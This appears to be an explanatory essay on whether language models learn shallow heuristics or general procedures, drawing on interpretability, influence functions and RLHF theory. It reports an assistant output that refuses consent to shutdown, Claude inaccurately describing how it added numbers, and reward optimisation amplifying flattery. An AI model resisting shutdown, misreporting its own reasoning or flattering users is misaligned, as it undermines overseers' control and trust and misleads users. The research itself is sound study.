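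Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, use research on grammar to argue more broadly that "Today's language models do not rely purely on shallow heuristics", though they accept that earlier ones often did. Their example is turning a statement into a question. "The child can sleep" becomes "Can the child sleep?", and a model could get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. But the same rule turns "The child who is tired can sleep" into the ungrammatical "Is the child who tired can sleep?" The correct rule depends on the sentence's structure and moves "can".

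In a 2018 experiment, neural networks learned the rule about word order. In 2025, other researchers trained models on the same sentences with a more realistic objective, and those models learned the rule about structure. So learning from strings of words doesn't inevitably produce the shallow pattern. Futrell and Mahowald also cite studies of what happens inside models. They concede that models still analyse some sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do, so their claim is compatible with models learning both shallow and deeper patterns.

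Futrell and Mahowald also complain about unfair tests. One study told models that "glart" could mean a group of aliens or the act of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald are professional linguists, and they weren't sure how to answer. A wrong answer reveals little about whether a model can use grammar, because many fluent speakers would also get it wrong.

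### Good directions from a bad map

The tests described so far detect wrong answers, but a model can give nearly perfect answers without having learned the structure that produced them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by training models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always proposed a legal turn.

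Their test relied on the fact that if two routes bring a taxi to the same junction, the same onward journeys are possible from there. A model that has learned the street map should therefore treat the two routes alike, but the models often didn't. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a model's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

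This made little difference on ordinary journeys, but it mattered when the taxi had to leave its planned route. For a model trained on efficient routes, even rare detours cut the share of successful journeys from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random wandering did much better, probably because its training data covered more of the ways streets connect.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues applied a similar idea to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. If the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, that law should have been easy to recover from its force predictions. Instead, the formula that best fitted those predictions made no physical sense and changed from one set of solar systems to another.

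These experiments show that accurate prediction, even on new examples, is not enough to establish that a model has learned the underlying structure. The models were small and built for a single task, so the results don't carry over directly to chatbots. The models also didn't need a correct map or Newton's law to do what they had been trained to do.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

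An altered task can also make a model look shallower than it is. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero. They also began to write less working as the puzzles got harder, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a way that carries over to harder problems.

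Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the help of Claude. The models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Fifteen discs need 32,767, which wouldn't fit within the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models he tried could write one. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution, because a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules.

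Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained errors, but he was right about the impossible puzzles, and his point about length holds for the largest towers. Even where the moves fit, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Its success rate would fall steeply as the tower grew, even if it followed the correct rule throughout.

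The output limit doesn't explain everything, though, because the models were already failing at around ten discs, and the moves for that many should fit comfortably. Being able to write the program isn't conclusive either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. The best evidence for the Apple researchers' view comes from a much shorter puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed a river crossing that takes only 11, and neither length nor impossibility can explain that failure, since the crossing was solvable. The researchers suggested that the model had seen far fewer examples of the river crossing, which would fit the results for unusual bases and rare ciphers.

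### What passing or failing a test shows

Passing a well-designed test shows that a model wasn't relying on the particular cue that the test removed. GPT-4o's stories show that it didn't use strange letters only because they were in the prompt. It could still have used another shortcut, and a model that passes in base eight may fail in base eleven. The conclusion also depends on how good the evidence is that the changed version was new to the model. Wu and colleagues note that their altered tasks may well have appeared in training data, in which case their results would overstate the models' flexibility.

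A failure shows that the model didn't do the task under those conditions. Before concluding that it had learned a shallow pattern, researchers have to rule out other explanations. The model may have missed the instruction, run out of space, made a slip in a long calculation or faced a question with no answer. Checking the control questions and the output length tests for some of these, and letting the model try several times helps identify slips.

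Wrong answers are often the best guide to depth, because a shallow pattern predicts which mistakes a model will make. A model that tends to use every number would probably subtract the five small kiwis, and one that favours likely text would probably write a fluent sentence about the apocalypse. Other mistakes don't suggest a shallow pattern. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) includes a case where DeepSeek-V3 had to add 411 and 421200 in base five. The right answer is 422111, and a model that ignored the base would have answered 421611. DeepSeek-V3 answered 422211. It carried correctly but got one digit wrong, which looks more like a slip than a habit of working in base ten.

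Most results fall between a clear pass and a clear failure. GPT-4's 38.6% in base nine was far below its score in base ten but far above chance. Wu and colleagues found that models which did better on a familiar task usually did better on the altered version too, so at least part of what they had learned carried over. They concluded that the same model can both reason and recite. A high score on a standard test is therefore still informative, but the score to rely on is the one from conditions like those in which the model will be used.

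## Testing depth by looking inside the model and at its training data

Changing the task can't distinguish two methods that give the same answer to every question asked, such as carrying digits and looking up two-digit sums in a complete table. Researchers can learn more by looking at what happens inside the model between the question and the answer, or by working out which training documents contributed to the answer.

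A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position using thousands of units called neurons. The numbers these parts produce for a particular prompt are called activations.

Researchers can study activations by training a small separate program, called a probe, to read information from them, such as the correct sum. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) points out that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. BERT probably had information it didn't use when it failed on HANS. To find out whether a part of the model affects the answer, researchers have to change that part's activation and see what happens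 to the answer.

### Changing an activation

Activation patching tests whether a part of a model helps to determine its answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, illustrate the method with the prompt "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. They first gave the model an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its activations. Then they ran the original prompt, replacing the activation of one part with the recorded one. If that part helps to determine the answer, 158 should become less likely and 38, the answer to the unrelated prompt, more likely.

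They scored each replacement by averaging two proportional changes, where P is a probability before the replacement and P* is the probability after it:

effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

Suppose a replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The first term is 2 and the second is 1, so the effect is 1.5. Repeating this for every part and many prompts shows which parts matter for the task, and together those parts form a circuit.

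Patching locates a calculation without explaining it. To explain it, researchers need a hypothesis precise enough to predict what further changes will do.

### A network that goes from memorising to calculating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found such a hypothesis for a small one-layer network. The network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and on the network's 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 = 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

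The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on new ones, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

When Nanda and colleagues analysed the finished network, they found that it added numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
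2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Totals of 113 or more need no extra step, because 113 hours make a whole number of turns.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
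4. It adds up the results for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Using several frequencies makes the right answer easier to distinguish from wrong ones. With a frequency of 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and an answer that was off by one would score 0.998. With the network's five frequencies, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and answers that are off by one score about −2.

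If this explanation is correct, removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output should make its predictions worse, and removing everything else should not. Nanda and colleagues tested both. Removing any of the five made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss (the penalty used in training) by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas based on single frequencies, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

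They then used the five frequencies to study earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and the frequencies played no part. The rotation method then gradually took over on the training pairs until about pass 9,400, but performance on new pairs stayed poor. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after that, as the memorised answers faded. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that had hampered the general one. Someone who tested the network at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised its training data, although much of the general method was already in place.

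The networks grokked only with weight decay or a similar constraint. Weight decay constantly shrinks a network's parameters during training. This favours the rotation method once it works, because that method needs smaller parameters than memorising the answers does.

The trained network's procedure worked on new pairs of numbers, but its angles were all multiples of 1/113 of a turn, so it would fail on a clock with 100 hours. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar use of trigonometric identities in a network that generates images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments where different training settings produced different mechanisms for addition, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that they might share.

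### Many partial rules in larger models

A small network that only does modular addition may have little in common with a language model. Nikankin and colleagues studied how four base models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, answer simple arithmetic questions without writing out steps. In their main example, Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt, where the later MLP layers compute the answer. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers.

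Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Several such rules together can pick out a single answer, such as 158, even though none of them can do so alone. If a second rule raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raised the scores of numbers below 165, only 158 would be raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics", and they classified 91% of the important neurons as part of it.

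To test the explanation, they switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy on questions where the rule applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other questions. The model still got many questions right, which is what we would expect if several rules contribute to each answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules relevant to a question did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from irrelevant rules.

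This mechanism is between a table and a general procedure, and is closest to the rules of thumb in the earlier addition example. A single rule covers many sums, so the model hasn't stored each answer separately, but the rules don't guarantee a correct result. The questions the model got wrong had a larger number of relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. This contradicted the researchers' suspicion that the model made mistakes when too few rules applied.

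Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and found no sudden change like grokking. The rules built up gradually and already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint they studied. They started with the first checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier period of memorisation.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the match exceeded 60%. The models also read numbers such as 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads each digit separately might learn a different method, because carrying digits depends on handling them one at a time. A model that writes out its working can also carry, even if it can't do so in a single step.

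*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons also handle word problems and computer code. It cites earlier work in which a circuit for simple arithmetic prompts failed on both. Its own test copies the activations of shared neurons from a run where the model succeeded into one where it failed. If this corrects the answer, the model already had the neurons it needed, but the unfamiliar format didn't activate them properly.

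### Addition and rhyme in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for the MLP layers, made of 30 million features. Features are units that often respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers used the substitute to trace which features led to an answer, then checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

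When Claude added 36 and 59, researchers found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table of single-digit sums to work out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Claude had evidently learned to describe the school method separately from learning to add, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of how it works.

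This method also relies on rules of thumb, but such rules can be very reliable. The last digit and an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum are enough to determine the answer. If Claude's estimates were always that close, its method would add two-digit numbers as accurately as carrying does.

The single-digit table also worked in unfamiliar settings. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected. So this part of Claude's arithmetic is deep relative to a change of context, even though it is a memorised table.

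The researchers then looked at how Claude writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line, which Claude ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, so it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they also activated a feature for "green", it wrote a line leading to that word. The same change had no effect at other positions.

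Across 25 other poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. Since Claude composed new lines to fit words the researchers had chosen, it can't have been reciting a stored couplet. Choosing an ending and writing towards it is closer to a general procedure. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or their method may have missed the features.

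A model can also use a shortcut and a more general method at once. Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state as an intermediate step. They also found a shortcut, a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the state.

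The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even the published explanations cover a small fraction of what the model does. The examples show that Claude can work in these ways, but not how often it does.

Some mechanisms may also look messy because researchers use the wrong tools. Networks that learn modular multiplication also grok, but their method seemed much harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had analysed it with a mathematical transform suited to addition. A transform suited to multiplication shows that the network converts multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷, which comes to 3. Failing to find a simple mechanism is therefore weak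 evidence that a model doesn't have one.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Researchers can also study an answer without understanding the mechanism behind it, by tracing the answer to documents in the training data. The most direct way to measure a document's contribution would be to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation with a large model, so researchers estimate the difference with influence functions.

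For a document z and an output whose log-probability is f, the influence is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the training penalty on the document. ∇ is the gradient, which measures how much a quantity changes as each parameter changes. H measures how sharply the penalty on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters change. The formula estimates how the document would shift the parameters and how that shift would affect the output.

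A model with one parameter shows how the approximation works. Suppose the parameter is the average of nine numbers and equals 10. Adding the number 20 to the set raises the average by 1, while the influence function predicts a rise of 10/9, or about 1.11. With 99 numbers instead of nine, the true rise would be 0.100 and the prediction 0.101.

The approximation is much rougher for a language model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had to approximate H, consider only the MLP layers and search only part of the training data. They also note that, for neural networks, influence functions have been a poor match for the results of actual retraining. The estimates instead describe a small adjustment to the finished model that keeps its behaviour close to what it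 was. Grosse and colleagues expect these estimates to miss larger reorganisations during training, which would include changes like grokking.

With those limits, they found that the documents that most influenced larger models had a more abstract connection to the output. In one example, the output was an AI assistant's statement that it would prefer to continue existing and didn't consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential documents shared phrases with this statement but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential documents included a story about a computer called Hal that wants its human crew to stay and one about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

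Influence was also spread over many documents. For the eight outputs that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no document had an influence above 1, which would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7, so it is unlikely that the models copied those outputs from a handful of sources. But the models' use of their training data was shallow in one respect. A document had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the document's influence fell almost to zero.

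### Documents that give answers and documents that show methods

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they solve mathematical problems. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer from two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. The models wrote out their working for the mathematical questions.

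If a model solves a problem by recalling its answer, documents that contain the answer should rank highly. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, the top 500 contained only two answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one. Some of the missing answers were in the 5 million documents but ranked lower. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps outside the top 500.

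Documents that showed how to solve a problem were more influential. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for every slope question included at least one that gave the method as a formula or as code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. There was mostly no such correlation between factual questions.

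Similar wording might have caused the correlation, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, though they found that the way the models laid out their working explained some of the original correlation. They also tested the rankings by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports using influence functions on fine-tuning data, but not necessarily on the much larger dataset behind the main results.

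The most serious objection is that 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents containing the answers that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the influential documents were clearly relevant, and because some documents in the sample contained answers but didn't rank highly. This argument is reasonable, especially for sums with small numbers, which should be common in any large sample of text. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't rule out recall on other problems.

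These findings are compatible with the bag of heuristics. To calculate (7 − 4) × 7, one of Cohere's models first wrote that 7 − 4 = 3, then that 3 × 7 = 21. It could have learned the order of the steps from documents that show the method and still used partial rules to calculate each step. Influence functions can't show whether it did, because they identify the documents that contributed to an answer without showing what the model learned from them.

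Researchers can test the effect of training data more directly by changing it. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained on abstract data generated by algorithms before training on ordinary text, code or mathematics, and this improved their later learning in several areas. The abstract data didn't consist of worked solutions like those Ruis and colleagues found, so the experiment supports the broader idea that models can learn reusable procedures from data without also learning facts from it.

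## How optimising a reward reweights a model's outputs

A base model gives some probability to good answers and some to bad ones, and RLHF changes those probabilities. In an idealised version of RLHF, where training finds the best possible solution, a formula gives each answer's new probability from its old probability, its reward and β, the weight of the KL penalty.

Suppose a reward model scores the three answers to the bread question. The bare diagnosis (A) gets 0, the practical advice (B) gets 0.5 and the flattery (C) gets 1. The base model gives these answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its average reward is 0.25.

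### Reward without a penalty

With no penalty, moving probability from A or B to C always raises the average reward, so the best solution is to answer C every time. For any set of answers, the average reward is highest only when all the probability is on the answers with the highest reward. If several answers tie, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Better rewards wouldn't prevent it, because a model would maximise even a perfect measure of human preferences by always giving the best answer. They concede that people may want only one good answer from a translation system. But a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and the model's single most probable output is often poor.

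### The best solution with a penalty

Let π be the model in training and π_ref its starting point, which in this example is the base model. For a given prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

*Learning When to Think* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for problems with a constraint. The reasoning goes like this:

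1. If the probability of one answer rises by a tiny amount, J changes at the rate r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β.
2. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so the increase has to come from another answer. At the best solution no such transfer can raise J, which means that the rate is the same for every answer.
3. The final −β is the same for every answer anyway, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must equal some constant c.
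4. Rearranging gives π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) × e^(−c/β). The last factor doesn't depend on the answer and only makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

When β is 1, the factors for A, B and C are 1, 1.65 and 2.72. They turn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.60, 0.49 and 0.27, which sum to 1.37. Dividing by that sum gives 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. Smaller values of β move the model further:

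| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2.2 |

The reward and β affect the output probabilities only through their ratio. Doubling both changes nothing, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward also changes nothing. Because the formula multiplies the starting probabilities, an answer that has zero probability under the starting model will still have zero probability afterward.

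*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) includes a companion result about models that miss the optimum:

J(π*) − J(π) = β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence is positive unless π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. The equation also shows that when β is small, a model can be quite far from π* and still score almost as well on the objective.

A language model has to produce this distribution one token at a time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives the token-level version of the formula, where the factor for each token depends on the rewards of the answers it could lead to. When β is 1, the probability of opening with "Great" rises from 0.10 to 0.20 because that word leads to C. To follow the formula exactly, a model would have to assess how well every unfinished answer could turn out.

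### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possibility before the evidence is seen. It multiplies each of these by how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to get the posterior. Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for the optimum has this form. The starting model is the prior, e^(r/β) corresponds to the probability of the evidence under each possibility, and the optimum is the posterior.

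This can be pictured as a filter on the base model's answers. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the example leaves the optimum unchanged and makes e^(r/β) a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability of keeping an answer. When β is 1, that probability is 0.37 for A, 0.61 for B and 1 for C, and the kept answers would be 44% A, 36% B and 20% C. When β is 0.1, the filter rejects about nine answers in ten, and almost all of those it keeps are flattery.

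Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this view as separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A model can behave badly because the target was wrong or because training didn't reach it. Reinforcement learning is one way to approach the target, and filtering a model's outputs is another. They note that reinforcement learning without the penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that approach a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

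In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) also treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a way of conditioning a pretrained model, much as a prompt does, but they aren't sure that this is the best way to understand RLHF.

Korbak and colleagues state several limits of their own account. It takes the reward model as given, although a language model can exploit a reward model's mistakes, and the people who supply the comparisons may not represent anyone else. It offers little help in choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why Bai and colleagues found that the average reward during RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

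### A rule for small changes

When β is very large, the optimal model is almost the same as the starting model. As 1/β rises from zero, each behaviour becomes more or less frequent at a rate that depends only on the starting model and the rewards.

For small values of 1/β, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Putting this into the formula gives

π*(y) ≈ π_ref(y) × [ 1 + ( r(y) − r̄ ) / β ]

where r̄ is the starting model's average reward. An answer becomes more frequent if its reward is above average and less frequent if it is below. To get the change for a whole behaviour, let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest, and add up the changes for the answers that show it:

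change in frequency ≈ (1/β) × Cov(g, r)

The covariance is the average of g × r minus the product of the averages of g and r, with all averages taken under the starting model. For flattery it is 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.075. The rule predicts a frequency of 0.175 when β is 1, and the exact value is 0.199. When β is 10, the prediction is 0.1075 and the exact value is 0.1077. The rule fails for large changes because it can predict impossible frequencies, such as −0.9 for A when β is 0.1.

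*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves an exact version that holds for any β. This version replaces the reward with e^(r/β) and divides the covariance by Z. For flattery, with β = 1, it gives 0.135 / 1.366 = 0.099.

The covariance also equals f × (1 − f) × d, where f is the behaviour's starting frequency and d is the difference in average reward between answers with and without it. Rare behaviours therefore change slowly at first. A behaviour that appeared in 1% of answers and had the same d as flattery would at first rise about a ninth as fast as flattery.

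The rule makes a behaviour more likely if it goes with high reward, whatever the reason. If people prefer answers with practical advice, and advice makes answers longer, then RLHF will make answers longer even if nobody likes length for its own sake. Length is a shallow cue here, and it becomes more likely because it accompanies good answers. Which features go with high reward in practice depends on the human comparisons.

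The same rule holds at every later point if we calculate the covariance under the current distribution. This explains why B's probability rises and then falls. B's reward of 0.5 is above the average at first, but the average reaches 0.5 at β ≈ 0.56, and B then loses probability to C. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives a similar rule for distillation, where a model learns to match a teacher model. A small step towards the teacher lowers the expected reward if the teacher tends to favour low-reward tokens.

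*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives the rates at which the average reward and the KL divergence from the starting model change as 1/β rises. The average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, and the KL divergence rises at 1/β times that variance, so neither can fall. For small changes, the gain in reward is therefore about √(2 × variance × KL), the square-root relation that Bai and colleagues found. In the example at β = 1, this formula gives a gain of 0.12, and the true gain is 0.13. But the variance changes as the model changes, and a model in the middle of training needn't be at the optimum for any β, so this doesn't explain why the relation held throughout their training runs.

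### Why common settings lead to one answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the formula to study diversity collapse, a large loss of variety among a model's answers to the same prompt. They found that with common settings, even training that reached the optimum would often produce a model whose answers lacked variety.

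Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, from which Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

A small difference in reward can greatly change the relative probability of two answers. When β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^100, or more than 10^43. If the two answers were equally probable at the start, the lower-scoring one practically disappears.

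When two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and they keep their starting ratio at every β. Suppose a program checks the bread answers and gives A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. The optimum is 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 when β is 1, and almost exactly 0.67, 0.33 and 0 when β is 0.1. A stays twice as probable as B. If the starting model had favoured A over B by a thousand to one, the optimum would too, and changing β would not restore the variety.

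GX-Chen and colleagues count equal rewards as another cause of collapse, but whether equal rewards cause it depends on the starting model. When correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps whatever variety the starting model had among them. It concentrates on one answer only if that answer was already much more likely than the others under the starting model.

### Forward and reverse KL

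The penalty used so far, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called the reverse KL. Swapping the two models gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). If a model is flexible enough to match the distribution it is fitted to, minimising either divergence leads to the same result. Many researchers still expect the reverse KL to make a model produce one kind of answer and the forward KL to make it produce them all, an intuition that comes from fitting a simple shape to a complicated one. For example, a single bell curve can't match a distribution with two peaks, so minimising the reverse KL typically puts it on one peak, while minimising the forward KL spreads it over both.

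GX-Chen and colleagues add that a penalty on the distance from the starting model is a different thing from fitting a target. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the original bread rewards and β = 0.1, this gives about 0.06, 0.06 and 0.88. The reverse penalty gave 0.0003, 0.02 and 0.98, so the forward penalty preserves more variety here, but it still puts most of the probability on C and would put nearly all of it there if β were much smaller. Answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio under this formula too. The choice between the two penalties therefore matters less than the value of β, the rewards and the starting probabilities.

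### Changing the rewards to keep variety

If the optimum itself lacks variety, changing the rewards can help. The ratio formula shows when two answers will have equal probability, which is when the less probable one has a reward that is higher by β × ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)). GX-Chen and colleagues use this in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good answer and takes the good answer z that the starting model finds most probable. It then gives every good answer the reward

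r(z) + β × ln( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

With the original bread rewards, a threshold of 0.5 and β = 0.1, B and C both count as good and z is B. C's reward changes from 1 to 0.61, and the optimal probabilities become 0.007 for A and 0.497 each for B and C. The method therefore discards differences in quality above the threshold. This is harmless for answers that are simply correct, but may not be for essays or advice.

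GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The model had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either. In all but one of the runs without MARA, it ended up giving only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A second reward model scored the results, and they counted how many distinct answers each model gave in ten attempts:

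| Training | Score from second reward model | Distinct answers in ten | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gains in variety are modest. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so the result for MARA with the reverse KL could easily be due to chance. Diversity of meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the answers, was no better than with ordinary training. In a test on designing drug molecules, MARA found slightly more high-reward molecules than a leading method, and its molecules were about as varied in structure.

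### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof uses the same formula. Since e^(r/β) is never zero, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. This guarantee is correct but weak. When β is 0.1, the bare diagnosis of dead yeast keeps a probability of 0.00027, so it would appear about once in every 3,700 answers.

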